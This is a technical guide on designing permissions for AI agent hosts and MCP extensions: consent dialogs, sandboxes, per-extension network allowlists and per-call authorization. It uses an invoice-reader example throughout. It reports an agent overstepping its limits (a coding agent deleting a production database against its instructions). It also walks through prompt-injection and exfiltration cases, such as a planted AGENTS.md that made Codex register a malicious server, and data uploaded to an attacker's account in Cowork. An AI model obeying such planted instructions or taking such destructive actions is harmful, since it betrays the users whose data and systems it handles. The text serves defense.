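- warn clearly that the operation may be dangerous;
- get the user's approval through a deliberate action, such as clicking a button;
- let the user cancel, and go no further without approval.

The rule covers only new one-click setups, so it does not require a dialog for a server that someone adds by editing a configuration file. It also treats installing and starting as one decision. If the command is `npx -y invoice-reader`, the clerk's click gives permission both to install the server and to enable it.

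Someone who knows npm could tell from that command that it downloads code, doesn't specify a version, and doesn't run a second command afterwards. The clerk would probably learn none of this. Neither could tell what the downloaded program does, since the harmless and malicious versions of invoice-reader have the same start command. The dialog is therefore most useful when the attack is in the command itself, such as an extra instruction to delete files.

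Delimarsky acknowledges three remaining risks: users may approve malicious commands despite the warning, attackers may write commands that look legitimate, and hosts may implement the dialog incorrectly. The proposal recommends sandboxes and signatures as additional protection but does not require them. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* likewise requires hosts to ask for consent but only advises them to run servers in a sandbox. A host can therefore follow every mandatory rule and still start invoice-reader with access to all the clerk's files.

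Hosts have struggled to implement the consent dialog. Delimarsky named Cursor and Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, as products that already asked for consent, and researchers have since found serious faults in both.

Cursor has had at least three flaws that could hide part or all of a command from the user approving it. *CVE-2025-54133 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a dialog that showed the command but not its arguments. OSV's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025) describes crafted links that avoided the standard warning and concealed the command. *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability* (Utevsky, July 2026), published by the security company Adversa AI, reported that the dialog still didn't reliably show what the user was approving. According to the report, Cursor displayed the command in a single-line field, so an attacker could push the harmful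 part off the screen by making the command long enough.

The fault in Visual Studio Code is more important for permission design, because the dialog showed the command and its arguments correctly. Oasis Security's *Envade* (2026) reports that the dialog displayed five fields from an installation link, while five more, including environment variables, were saved without being shown. An attacker could supply a normal-looking command with a hidden variable that made the runtime load the attacker's code first. SEP-1024 mentions the command and its arguments but not environment variables, so a dialog could show everything SEP-1024 lists and still not reveal this attack.

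The dialog also did not show the HTTP headers that the host would send to a remote server. An attacker could put their own login credentials in those headers, and the user's agent would then work inside the attacker's account. If invoice-reader were a remote server, the clerk's invoices could end up in that account without any code running on the clerk's computer.

Microsoft fixed both problems in version 1.119.1 by showing environment variables, environment variable files, and headers. Oasis also advises users to check for working directories they did not set, which can matter because `npx` may run a copy of a program from the folder where it starts.

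A host can avoid all these faults by building the dialog from the same record that its launcher uses. The host should show every field that affects the launch, put each argument on its own line, and reject any field it can't display. The dialog should also state the limits in plain words, such as "can read the invoices folder", because the clerk can judge that much more easily than a command.

Consent dialogs stop links from starting code automatically. Infosecurity Magazine's *'CursorJack’ Attack Path Exposes Code Execution Risk in AI Development Environment* reports tests from January 2026 in which a malicious link worked only if the user clicked it and then approved the installation. Once the user approves, their protection depends on what the process can access.

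### Setting the limits before launch

Clause A4 of Grida's *Execution authority* requires the host to set a process's limits before the process starts. These limits cover the files it can read and write, the network destinations it can reach, the programs it may start, how long it may run, and any credentials it receives. The process can't change them, and they also apply to every process it starts.

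For invoice-reader, the host could follow this procedure:

1. Take the approved start command, with the full path of the installed program, its arguments and its working directory.
2. List the folders the server may read: the invoices folder, its own program files and the system libraries it needs.
3. List the folders it may write to, which here means one private temporary folder.
4. Create an empty set of environment variables and add only the ones on the reviewer's list.
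5. Close every inherited file except the channels that carry messages between the host and the server.
6. Deny network access, unless the clerk has granted it separately.
7. Start the server with these limits already in force, in a process tree of its own.
8. If the host can't apply one of the limits, refuse to start the server and tell the clerk which limit failed.
9. When the clerk disables the server, stop every process in its tree.

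The host has to apply the limits before the server starts, because a server that runs unrestricted for even a second can read a password file. The host also has to apply the same limits each time it restarts the server after a crash. If the clerk later wants the server to read a second folder, the host should stop the server and start it again with new limits.

The server should be able to read its own folder but not write to it. Otherwise it could change its program after the reviewer has checked it, and the host would start the altered version next time.

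Invoice-reader needs one credential, the token for the ledger. Grida lets an extension receive a credential only if the host has recorded which service the credential is for, how long it lasts and how the extension may store it. A token that can only post entries is better than the clerk's own login, because the server can read and could misuse any credential it receives.

A local server can also accept connections from other programs. The *Security Best Practices* warns that a web page may be able to reach an insecure server left running on the user's machine. It recommends communicating through standard input and output, which only the host can use, or else requiring an access token or using a restricted local channel. By default, Grida does not let a confined process listen for local connections. Invoice-reader communicates only through standard input and output, so the restriction doesn't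 affect it.

These limits would have blocked much of the LiteLLM attack. FutureSearch found that the malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, sent them to the attackers' server, and tried to install a program that would keep running afterwards. Inside invoice-reader's confinement, it could have read the ledger token and the invoices, but not the other files. It could not have contacted the attackers' server or saved a program in the clerk's home folder. A limit on the number of processes would also have stopped the bug from crashing the machine.

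### When the host cannot enforce the limits

Grida's clause A9 requires the host to withhold an extension if the current system can't enforce its limits. This can be unpopular. If a clerk's computer lacks the right sandbox, an extension that works for colleagues won't start, and the clerk may reasonably ask why the host can't run it anyway.

Running invoice-reader normally would mislead the clerk, who would believe the limits still applied. The clerk may have enabled it only because the set-up screen showed that it could access just one folder. If the host drops that restriction without telling the clerk, it gives the extension access the clerk never agreed to.

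Grida lets users run agent commands without confinement in a mode called Full access. The host must label this mode as unsandboxed and must not switch to it because a restricted launch failed. Removing passwords from the environment does not make Full access safe, because the process can still read credential files and data from the user's other programs.

This is a sensible compromise for developers who need to test an extension on an unsupported system. An office that handles invoices would probably be better off letting only an administrator choose it.

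### Sandboxes, containers and WebAssembly

The *Security Best Practices* lists containers, application sandboxes and chroot as ways to restrict a server. Chroot changes which folder a process uses as its root directory but does not restrict network access, so it isn't enough alone. WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that run inside a restricted runtime, is another option.

| Method | What the extension can reach | What can go wrong | Main cost |
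|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Whatever the host's policy allows | The policy may overlook a system service that can start programs or supply passwords | A separate policy for each operating system |
| Container | Its own files and processes, any folders the host shares with it, and usually the internet unless the host blocks it | The host may share too many folders, or an attacker may exploit a flaw in the kernel | Container software and disk space, and usually a Linux virtual machine on Windows or macOS |
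| WebAssembly | Only the functions the host provides | A function may be too broad, or the runtime may have a flaw | The publisher has to compile the program for it, and many existing libraries won't work unchanged |

WebAssembly has the best default for an extension, because a module can't open a file or a connection until the host gives it a function to do so. But most MCP servers are ordinary Node.js or Python programs. Invoice-reader's PDF library contains native code, so the publisher would have to recompile it for WebAssembly and test it, and might have to replace parts of it.

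A container can run most existing Linux servers without changes, and the start-up delay in the AgentBound tests was small. Those tests did not cover the burden on an office computer that has no container software.

An operating-system sandbox is therefore probably the best choice for the clerk's laptop. It starts quickly and can run the program unmodified. The host's developers have to do most of the work, because Windows, macOS and Linux have different controls and a rule that works on one may have no equivalent on another.

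An extension in an operating-system sandbox or an ordinary Linux container shares a kernel, the core of the operating system, with other programs. If the reviewer has strong reasons to suspect an extension, a separate virtual machine isolates it better but uses more memory. Such an extension should usually not be on the clerk's computer at all.

### Who may enable an extension

The user can enable an extension, and in a company an administrator can enable it for them. Two attacks in 2026 show why project files and the model should not be able to enable extensions.

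Likhith reported that Miasma, the worm behind the Phantom Gyp attack, left start-up commands for coding agents in repositories. A developer who downloads such a repository also downloads the command. If the host runs project commands when a session begins, opening the folder starts the attacker's program, even though the developer has not installed or approved an extension.

In the second case, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported on 22 October 2026 that a customer's Downloads folder contained a malicious AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for AI agents. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it directed OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious npm package. Forever's software blocked the installation before any code ran. The researchers could not determine how the file had reached the computer.

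David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, describes how the file instructed Codex to add an MCP server to its own settings. The server's start command installed the package. The settings apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in any folder would run the command too. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* points out that deleting the text file does not undo the agent's changes to the settings.

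The start command used macOS's job launcher, which Forever says kept the installation outside Codex's control. When a program asks a system service to start a process, that process may run outside the program's process tree, where limits on the tree don't apply. The sandbox therefore has to block access to such services as well.

Forever found that Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts. Most tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The figure comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks, but even a much lower success rate would be a problem if a website can deliver the AGENTS.md file. Forever showed that a web page could save one to the Downloads folder without a click, although a person still had to start an agent there.

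Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, explains that, as a safeguard, Codex ignores these instruction files in untrusted folders, but having worked in Downloads before is enough to make it a trusted folder. Many editors and agents have a similar feature, often called workspace trust, which gives people a chance to look at an unfamiliar project before its settings take effect.

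But trust in a folder also covers anything added to it later. A developer may have trusted a repository a year before Miasma wrote to it, and the contents of Downloads are meant to change. Workspace trust is a reasonable basis for letting the agent read a project's instructions, but anything with a start command needs its own enable permission, tied to the exact command and settings the user approved.

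Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instructions in its folder is working as intended. That is a fair defense of reading the file, but a less convincing one of what happened next, since a host does not have to let the agent edit the list of programs the host will start. If Codex had treated the new entry as a request, the file could have made a strange question appear on the screen but could not have started a server.

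So project files and the model may propose an extension, but they may not enable it. A host can enforce this in three ways:

- It prevents the agent's file tools and shell from changing the settings that contain start commands.
- It keeps its record of enabled extensions outside the project, where neither the agent nor an extension can write.
- Before each launch, it compares the whole entry, including environment variables, with the one the user approved. If anything differs, the entry becomes a proposal again.

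The comparison is needed even if the settings are protected, because a project file can change through an ordinary update from the repository.

Under the rule above, a team can still keep agent settings in the repository so that every new colleague gets the same tools. Each colleague confirms a server once, or an administrator approves the exact entry for everyone. Administrator approval is the only practical method for agents that run overnight with nobody to ask. Some teams already review changes to their settings files. Apache Magpie, a collection of agent skills for software projects, treats its Codex settings as policy and has people review them in Git. This review is valuable, but an attacker with a maintainer's stolen credentials may be able to bypass it.

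A host can also start project code indirectly. Grida points out that a build service or a code-checking tool may load project files that the agent has edited. If the tool runs outside the sandbox, the edited code runs there too. The host has to confine these tools as well, or stop them from loading project code automatically.

### Enabling a skill

Enabling a skill doesn't start a process. Its scripts run later through the agent's own shell, so the limits on a server process don't apply to them.

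In some hosts, a skill can become available without anybody enabling it. According to Apache Magpie's instructions, Codex looks for skills in `.agents/skills` folders from the current directory up to the top of the repository, and follows links to skill folders stored elsewhere. Anyone who can add a file to the repository can therefore offer the model new instructions and scripts. The host should apply the rule for servers here too, listing a new skill as a proposal and hiding its description from the model until the user accepts it.

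Li and colleagues cite a skill-based attack campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations during July 2026 and collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and package-manager tokens. An unrestricted shell on a developer's computer can usually read all of these. Li and colleagues also point out that even when a host sandboxes a skill, nobody can tell whether the sandbox is adequate, because the format they studied does not require a skill to state what it needs.

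Suppose the clerk enables a skill for month-end accounts that includes a script to add up the invoices. The host could run the script in its own sandbox, with access only to the invoices folder. This protects the clerk if the script contains hidden code, which the model would not detect because it normally receives only the script's output.

But the skill's instructions can also tell the model to run a command itself, and that command runs in the ordinary shell. If the shell can read the clerk's whole home folder, an attacker can leave out the script and put the command in SKILL.md. Any skill the clerk enables can therefore do whatever the shell allows, so the host should set the shell's limits for the least trustworthy skill. The host should also clean the shell's environment so that a skill's script does not inherit passwords meant for the developer's other programs. Apache Magpie does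 this by starting Codex through a special launcher.

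## Giving one extension access to the network

Refusing invoice-reader's tool calls doesn't stop the running server from sending data out, so network access needs its own permission. A server that can contact any address can also download new code after the reviewer has checked the old code.

The host should therefore start the server with no network access and add destinations one at a time. The reviewer's list for invoice-reader has only one, `https://ledger.example.com:443`.

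### What counts as a destination

Clause A6 of Grida's design defines a destination by its scheme, host and port. Requiring `https` prevents the server from sending invoices unencrypted. The full host name excludes other computers in the same domain, such as `files.example.com`, and the port excludes other services on the ledger's own machine.

Many products accept looser entries. In Claude Code, an entry without a port allows every port on that host. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* describes wildcards such as `*.example.com`, which cover a domain and all its subdomains.

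Grida also requires the host to put each destination into a standard form before comparing it with the permission, because people can write the same address in several ways. Some entries are ambiguous, such as Anthropic's example `::1:443`, which could be a single IPv6 address or a shorter address followed by a port. Claude Code blocks every possible reading of an ambiguous entry in a deny list, and never lets an ambiguous entry in an allow list cover more than the user wrote. Other hosts could sensibly copy this rule.

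Some products allow more network access by default than their descriptions suggest. Stacklok's *Network isolation* explains that ToolHive, which runs MCP servers in containers, isolates every server's network by default. But if neither the user nor ToolHive's registry supplies a list of destinations, a built-in profile permits all outbound web traffic. According to Obot's *MCP Server Egress Control*, Obot also lets a hosted server with no listed domains contact any destination, unless an administrator changes the default. Anyone evaluating a host should check what it allows when no list is supplied.

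### How the host enforces the permission

The host can enforce invoice-reader's network permission in seven steps:

1. Start the extension in an isolated network with no connection to the outside.
2. Provide one way out through a proxy, a program that the host runs to make connections on the extension's behalf.
3. When a request arrives, work out which extension sent it.
4. Compare the destination with that extension's permission, and refuse the request if they don't match.
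5. Look up the address behind the destination's name, check that it is a permitted kind of address, and connect to that same address.
6. Send the connection out by the computer's normal route.
7. If the reply redirects the extension to another destination, go back to step 3.

Step 1 makes the proxy compulsory. Hosts usually give a program the proxy's address through environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which the program can ignore. If the dishonest invoice-reader still had a direct connection, it would bypass the proxy. Claude Code on Linux therefore runs sandboxed commands in a separate network namespace, which has no connection to the user's network. ToolHive connects each server's container to its own internal network, so a program that ignores the variables can't connect directly to outside networks.

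Some legitimate programs ignore the variables too. Anthropic lists plain `ssh` and most database drivers among the tools that can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox, even to an allowed host. ToolHive's isolation supports only web traffic. Anthropic and the company behind ToolHive both suggest running such programs without the destination limits, but then a program that needs only one database can connect to every address the computer can reach. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, handles these programs better because, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, it can apply destination rules to database clients and other programs that don't use web protocols.

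Products identify the calling extension in different ways. ToolHive gives each server its own proxy, so the proxy that receives a request shows which server sent it. Permit.io's *Authorization & Trust* describes a proxy that requires a token tied to one approved workflow. This works only if other extensions can't read the token.

OpenShell identifies the program file that opened the connection. It records the file's digest the first time it sees the file and refuses later connections if the file has changed. This works well for compiled programs, but many MCP servers run under Node.js, and two of them in the same sandbox would both appear as `node`. For a host with many such servers, a separate proxy or sandbox for each extension is probably the most reliable choice.

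### Permission and route

Suppose the clerk's office sends all internet traffic through a company proxy, and the clerk's computer also has a VPN connection to the payroll system. Under Grida's clause A2, the host network is "a route, not a grant". Invoice-reader should connect to the ledger through the proxy, and its permission doesn't need to mention the proxy because the proxy is only part of the path. The VPN connection does not give invoice-reader permission to contact the payroll system.

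A host that ignores this distinction may let an extension contact anything the computer can reach, including the payroll system. Or its sandbox may not use the company's route, so the ledger connection fails in the office and somebody turns off the sandbox to restore the connection.

Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* examines version 0.0.65 of sandbox-runtime, the open-source package on which Anthropic built Claude Code's sandbox. This version can forward traffic to one fixed company proxy, but it can't follow the scripts some companies use to choose a proxy for each destination. Turning off the sandbox may not help, since an ordinary Node.js program doesn't automatically follow those scripts either.

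When a connection goes through a company proxy, the proxy may look up the ledger's address itself, and the host then can't check which computer the connection reached. Claude Code therefore skips its check for local addresses on connections it sends through a company proxy. Grida allows a host to use such a proxy but forbids it from claiming to block addresses it can't see. A company proxy that decrypts traffic for inspection can also read the invoices and the ledger token.

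### Why a shared allowlist fails

The shared list that let invoice-reader send invoices to the file-sharing site becomes riskier with every extension the clerk adds. If ten extensions each need three addresses, with no overlap, each extension can contact all thirty, including 27 it doesn't need.

A shared list also makes withdrawing one extension's access unreliable, because the host can't remove an address that another extension still needs. Grida warns of race conditions too. For example, another extension might start while the host is editing the list, and the host might save an older copy that still contains the address it just removed.

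Even with separate lists, changing the record may not end a connection that is already open. Permit.io's proxy doesn't recheck encrypted tunnels that it passes through without decrypting, so data can keep flowing until the client closes the tunnel or the tunnel times out from inactivity. When the clerk withdraws a network permission, the host should also close that extension's open connections.

Grida found that sandbox-runtime keeps one set of network rules for the whole process that manages the sandboxes. A host can give each command its own file limits, but all the commands share one list of network destinations. Grida suggests running a separate managing process for each extension, adding another proxy that can tell callers apart, or using a different sandbox.

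Claude Code applies one list of allowed sites to its shell commands, including those run by subagents. If a user lets its tool for fetching web pages read from a site without asking, sandboxed shell commands can also contact that site and could send it data. The list doesn't limit invoice-reader, because Claude Code runs local MCP servers and hooks outside the sandbox.

In one mode, Claude Code can also approve a list of hosts for a single command, and the approval expires when the command ends. So it can already apply narrower permissions than its shared list.

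VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* describes a separate list of allowed domains for each local server. VS Code ignores allowed domains in the settings that all servers share, but applies shared deny rules to every sandboxed server. However, turning on the sandbox makes VS Code approve the server's tool calls automatically. If the clerk sandboxed invoice-reader to restrict it to the ledger, VS Code would stop asking before each `post_entry`. A host should keep sandboxing and automatic approval as separate settings, because a sandbox can't check whether €500 is the right amount.

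Docker's *Local policy* allows rules for every sandbox on a machine or for one named sandbox, but has no separate rules for the extensions inside a sandbox.

| Tool | What one list covers | Can two extensions have different lists? |
|---|---|---|
| sandbox-runtime 0.0.65, as Grida found | Everything one managing process runs | Only with separate managing processes |
| Claude Code | Shell commands, but not local MCP servers | No |
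| Cursor | The sandbox for a user or a workspace | Not within one workspace |
| Docker Sandboxes | All sandboxes, or one | Only in separate sandboxes |
| NVIDIA's OpenShell | Named programs in one sandbox | Yes, if they run as different programs or in separate sandboxes |
| VS Code | One local server, on macOS or Linux | Yes |
| Stacklok's ToolHive | One server | Yes |
| Obot | One hosted server | Yes, with an additional firewall product |

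### Decisions for invoice-reader

Suppose the ledger is a commercial service with thousands of customers, and the clerk's publishing extension has permission to contact `https://files.example.net:443`. The host might have to decide on these connections from invoice-reader:

| Attempted connection | Decision | Can destination control stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger's approved address | Allow | There is nothing to stop, unless the server sends the wrong data |
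| A redirect from the ledger to another host | Refuse, unless invoice-reader has permission for that host | Yes, if the proxy checks every new connection |
| The ledger's name, when it resolves to a private address | Refuse, unless the permission includes private addresses | Yes, if the host does the lookup and connects to the address it checked |
| `https://files.example.net:443` | Refuse | Yes, if the proxy can tell the two extensions apart |
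| A DNS lookup with invoice data in the name | Refuse to look it up | Yes, if the server can't make lookups of its own |
| An upload to the ledger under a stranger's account | Refuse, if the host can check the account | No, because the destination is correct |

A redirect can be dangerous even when invoice-reader has permission for both destinations, because the server might send the ledger token to the second one. Grida requires the host to remove credentials from a redirected request unless a separate permission covers the new destination. A proxy that only passes encrypted traffic along can't do this, so the extension's own web library or a proxy that decrypts the request must do it. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, advises servers not to follow redirects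 by default.

Private addresses belong to the user's machine or local network, where services often trust any connection from inside. On many cloud machines, one local address provides login credentials to programs that request them. Whoever controls a domain name decides which address it points to, so an approved name can lead to one of these services. They can also give a harmless address when the host checks and a private one a moment later, which is called DNS rebinding. Syed recommends checking the address when connecting, and Grida requires the host to connect to the exact address it checked.

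Products differ in which private addresses they block. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code has refused names that resolve only to the user's own machine or to the cloud credentials address, but it lets an approved name resolve to other computers on the company network. OpenShell allows this for an exact name but not for a wildcard. Cursor blocks private addresses by default, and Grida requires explicit permission for any of them.

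The looser rules suit a company that runs its ledger on its own network. But that company would need only one extra setting under Grida's rule, and a connection to an online ledger should never reach a computer in the clerk's office.

A program can leak data through DNS, the system that turns names into addresses, even when the host refuses every connection. It can put data in the name it looks up, and the lookup normally reaches a server chosen by the owner of that domain. The host should therefore give invoice-reader no direct access to DNS and let the proxy look up a name only after approving it. OpenShell approves names before looking them up. If a host gives an extension a DNS service, that service should answer only for approved names.

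### Data sent to an allowed host

Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes how the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an upload under a stranger's account in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork limited outbound traffic to a list of domains, but the list included Anthropic's own service. An attacker could therefore make the agent upload the user's files to that service under the attacker's account. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

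Almost every agent host has to contact a model provider, so other hosts could easily make the same mistake. Grida treats the host and each extension as separate principals, so the host can contact its provider without adding that provider to invoice-reader's list.

Data can also leak without an upload. In May 2026, Willison discussed a Microsoft case involving OneDrive, which can create download links that work without a login. Because such a link is short, a prompt injection could leak it through a channel that would never carry the file itself, and the attacker could then download the file.

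Sites that host other people's content pose a similar problem. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let someone steal data, because anyone can have an account there. It also warns about domain fronting, in which a program gives the proxy an approved name but asks for a different site inside the encrypted connection. By default, OpenShell decrypts web traffic and checks that the two names match.

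Controlling credentials can help keep documents out of the stranger's account. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes a firewall outside the sandbox that adds or replaces the credentials on requests to a chosen destination. If the dishonest invoice-reader tried to log in to the ledger with the stranger's credentials, such a firewall could replace them with the company's, and the stolen documents would go to the company's own account.

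Claude Code has a feature that sounds similar but would probably not stop this upload. It gives the program a placeholder instead of the real token, and the proxy swaps in the token on requests to approved destinations, so the program can't steal it. But a request that already contains a stranger's key has no placeholder to replace, so the proxy would presumably forward it unchanged. To block it, the host would need a rule that refuses any request to the ledger without the placeholder. Even then, the ledger might accept a key somewhere the proxy doesn't check, such as the request body.

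The host can also restrict what an extension does at an approved destination. OpenShell and Docker can allow only certain web methods and paths, so a reviewer could let invoice-reader post new entries but not upload attachments. By default, OpenShell logs requests that break these rules but doesn't block them unless the user turns blocking on.

Inspecting the content of a request is harder. Each ledger entry might have a description field, where a malicious server could put text from another document. A filter might recognise a bank account number, but the server could encode it first. The proxy also has to decrypt everything it inspects, which creates another place where somebody could steal invoices. Limiting the files that invoice-reader can read is more dependable, because the server can't send a document it has no access to.

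### Allowlists that failed

Several faults between 2025 and 2026 caused hosts to apply a different limit from the one the user had set. SecurityWeek reported two in Claude Code's network sandbox. In one, a setting that should have blocked all outbound traffic allowed all of it. Anthropic released a fix in November 2025. In the other, which the researcher Aonan Guan found, a malformed host name could get past the check and lead to an unapproved destination.

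OSV's *Claude Code has a Domain Validation Bypass* (2026) describes a matching rule that was too loose. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages accepted some attacker-controlled addresses as trusted domains and could contact them without prompting the user.

A host can avoid much of this by rejecting malformed names, comparing complete host names, and using the same parsed address for both the check and the connection. It should also treat an empty list as "allow nothing". Its developers should test that case, since a user who chooses the strictest setting is unlikely to check whether it works.

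Sometimes the allowlist is correct but the sandbox isn't running. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that GitLab's agent runs without its sandbox if the sandbox can't start and nobody has made it compulsory. ToolHive logs a warning and drops its network isolation if a user connects a server directly to the host's network without explicitly asking for isolation. The host should refuse to start the server instead.

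### Remote servers

If invoice-reader were a remote server, the host could require its exact address and refuse redirects, but it could not limit where the server sends an invoice afterwards. Obot excludes remote servers from its network limits for this reason.

Each call to `read_invoice` would have to include the contents of the PDF, which would disclose the whole invoice to the server's operator. The host should state this on the permission screen. It can reduce this exposure by sending only the pages the tool needs and by giving the server a token that can post entries but not read old ones. Beyond that, the clerk's company depends on the operator's security and on any contract it has with the operator.

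A remote server can also provide a way out of a sandbox that otherwise has no network access. In Docker's sandboxes, a gateway connects to the remote MCP server, so a tool call can carry data out even if commands inside the sandbox can't contact anything. Docker's *MCP* also warns that connecting a server doesn't restrict the sandbox's other traffic, so the host has to control both that traffic and the tool calls that go through the gateway.

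A company that needs a network tool but doesn't want to trust an outside operator can run the tool's server itself. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a preview feature that connects Anthropic's hosted agents to MCP servers inside a customer's network. The company can then limit the server's connections, although the results still go to the model provider.

### Extensions that need the open web

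Some extensions can't work with a list of destinations. The sites a research tool visits may depend on its search results, so they can't be listed in advance, and asking the clerk about each one would quickly overwhelm them.

Grida allows unrestricted network access for one extension if the user explicitly chooses it, the host displays the choice, and the user can withdraw it. Without this option, users would probably turn off the sandbox or add a wildcard to a list that every extension shares. Under Grida's rule, the research tool can visit any site while invoice-reader can still contact only the ledger.

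The host should keep the research tool's file and process limits in place and give it no access to the clerk's documents. The tool can still leak whatever the model includes in a search, such as a supplier's name and bank details, so the rules for tool calls have to cover the contents of searches.

Grida's unrestricted setting removes all control over destinations, including private addresses. The research tool needs public web pages, but it doesn't need to contact the office printer. ToolHive has a useful middle option that allows all web destinations but still sends traffic through the proxy and blocks connections to the user's own machine. A host could offer this as "Can contact any website" and reserve fully unrestricted access for programs that can't use a proxy.

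## Authorising individual tool calls

A call permission covers one tool with particular arguments, so it can allow a ledger entry of €50 and block one of €50,000. A network permission must allow or block both, because both go to the same address.

### The path of one call

When the model wants to use `post_entry`, the call should go through these steps:

1. The model writes a request that names the tool and gives an account and an amount.
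2. The host looks up the tool under its own identifier for the extension, since another server may offer a tool with the same name.
3. It checks the arguments against the tool's schema.
4. It works out what the arguments refer to, such as which file a path really leads to.
5. It applies the rules, which allow the call, deny it or tell the host to ask someone.
6. If a rule says to ask, the host shows a person the tool and all its arguments, and waits.
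7. It sends the server exactly the arguments it checked.
8. It checks the result before passing it to the model.
9. It records the call, the rule that applied, any answer from a person, and the outcome.

The host repeats these steps for every call, even if the same tool ran a moment ago. Surapani and colleagues connect this to complete mediation, an old security principle under which a system checks each access when it happens instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start.

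The host has to enforce the rules itself, because an instruction to the agent such as "never post more than €500" may influence the model but doesn't stop the call. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call, although its instructions prohibited destructive operations.

### Why deny rules come first

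Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. A narrower rule later in the order can't override that match. In an example from Anthropic, a deny rule for all `aws` commands blocks `aws s3 ls` even if an allow rule names that exact command.

Deny rules override allow rules, even narrower ones, although people usually expect a specific exception to override a general rule. This is partly because different people set the rules. If the narrower rule took precedence, a clerk who clicked "don't ask again" could override an administrator's ban without knowing it existed. It also isn't always clear which rule is narrower. An allow rule for entries under €500 and a deny rule for the payroll account both match a €200 payroll entry, and neither is more specific. Finally, a wrong allow rule can go unnoticed for months, whereas a wrong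 deny rule gets reported because it stops somebody's work.

The drawback of letting deny rules override allow rules is that nobody can write a broad ban with exceptions. A deny rule covering every tool would also block `read_invoice`, even if another rule allowed it. To deny everything else, the host has to refuse calls by default when no rule matches. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* describes a system for company agents that refuses any request no rule permits and lets a rule that forbids a call override one that permits it.

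The host should also check ask rules before allow rules. Docker's agent software checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules. With that order, a general allow rule for `post_entry` would take effect before the host reached a rule to ask about large amounts.

Claude Code users can install add-ons called mods, some of which answer permission checks. On a computer without company-managed settings or a company login, one of these mods can override the user's deny rule and approve a tool call. A host that keeps the four permissions separate shouldn't allow this, because it lets one piece of third-party code grant permissions to another.

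### Rules for invoice-reader

The reviewer's list told the host to ask about every posting. After the clerk has approved several weeks of routine entries, the company decides to let small ones through, and an administrator writes these rules:

| Order | Tool | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_invoice` | The file is outside `/accounts/invoices` | Deny |
| 2 | `post_entry` | The amount is over €500, or is zero or less | Ask |
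| 3 | `read_invoice` | The file is inside `/accounts/invoices` | Allow |
| 3 | `post_entry` | The amount is above zero and no more than €500 | Allow |
| 4 | Any other call | No rule matches | Deny |

The default would refuse those files even without the deny rule. The deny rule keeps them blocked if somebody later clicks "always allow" for `read_invoice`, because the new allow rule can't override it.

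The lower limit on amounts is easy to forget. An example policy from AWS lets an agent process refunds of less than $500. A refund of -$10,000 also meets that condition, so the policy relies on the refund tool to reject negative amounts.

Here is how the host would handle three calls:

| Call | Schema check | What the host finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_invoice("/accounts/invoices/march-014.pdf")` | Pass | An ordinary file in the folder | Allow |
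| `post_entry("4200", 1850)` | Pass | An entry over €500 | Ask, showing the account and amount |
| `read_invoice("/accounts/invoices/new/latest.pdf")` | Pass | A link to `/accounts/payroll/salaries.pdf` | Deny |

The path in the last call begins with the right folder, so a rule that compared only the text would allow it. The host has to follow the link and check the real location. Claude Code does this for its own file tools. An allow rule applies only if both the requested path and the file it leads to match, while a deny rule applies if either does. When the tool opens the file, it also confirms that the path still leads to the same place, in case the link changed after the check.

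The host can't make that last check for invoice-reader, because the server opens the file. But if the server's process is confined so that it can read only the invoices folder and its own program files, it can't read the payroll file through a link, no matter when the link was created.

Shell commands are much harder to check than two named arguments. Anthropic warns that a rule meant to restrict the download program `curl` to GitHub addresses can fail if the command includes an extra option or follows a redirect. It also says that a deny rule for a shell command is not a security boundary around the program, because the model can start the same program with a differently worded command.

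The administrator couldn't write the invoice-reader rules directly in Claude Code's settings, because rules for MCP tools can specify a tool but can't set conditions on its arguments. The company would need a hook that checks the path or amount before each call. The hook can allow the call, block it or force a prompt, but the deny and ask rules in the settings still apply.

### What the protocol asks of hosts

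The current Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It also advises hosts to make clear which tools the model can use, indicate when one runs, and ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. Hosts should also set time limits on calls, log them, and show the user the arguments before sending them, so that the user can notice any private data they contain.

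The specification uses "should" for all of this, so a host can follow every mandatory rule without ever requesting approval for a tool call. The survey of 41 hosts found that many don't request approval by default.

Tool annotations can help a host decide when to ask the user for approval, but the host can't be sure they are accurate. A server can use them to state whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. If the server omits any of these, the default assumes the worst. According to a March 2026 post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the design how a host could use a flag it couldn't trust. The project decided to call every annotation a hint and let each host decide how much weight to give it.

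Labels can still be useful as warnings. Even a dishonest publisher has little reason to label a harmless tool "destructive", so a host can use labels to add approval prompts but not to remove them. Docker's software classifies a call as safe if the server labels the tool read-only, which is reasonable only for vetted servers.

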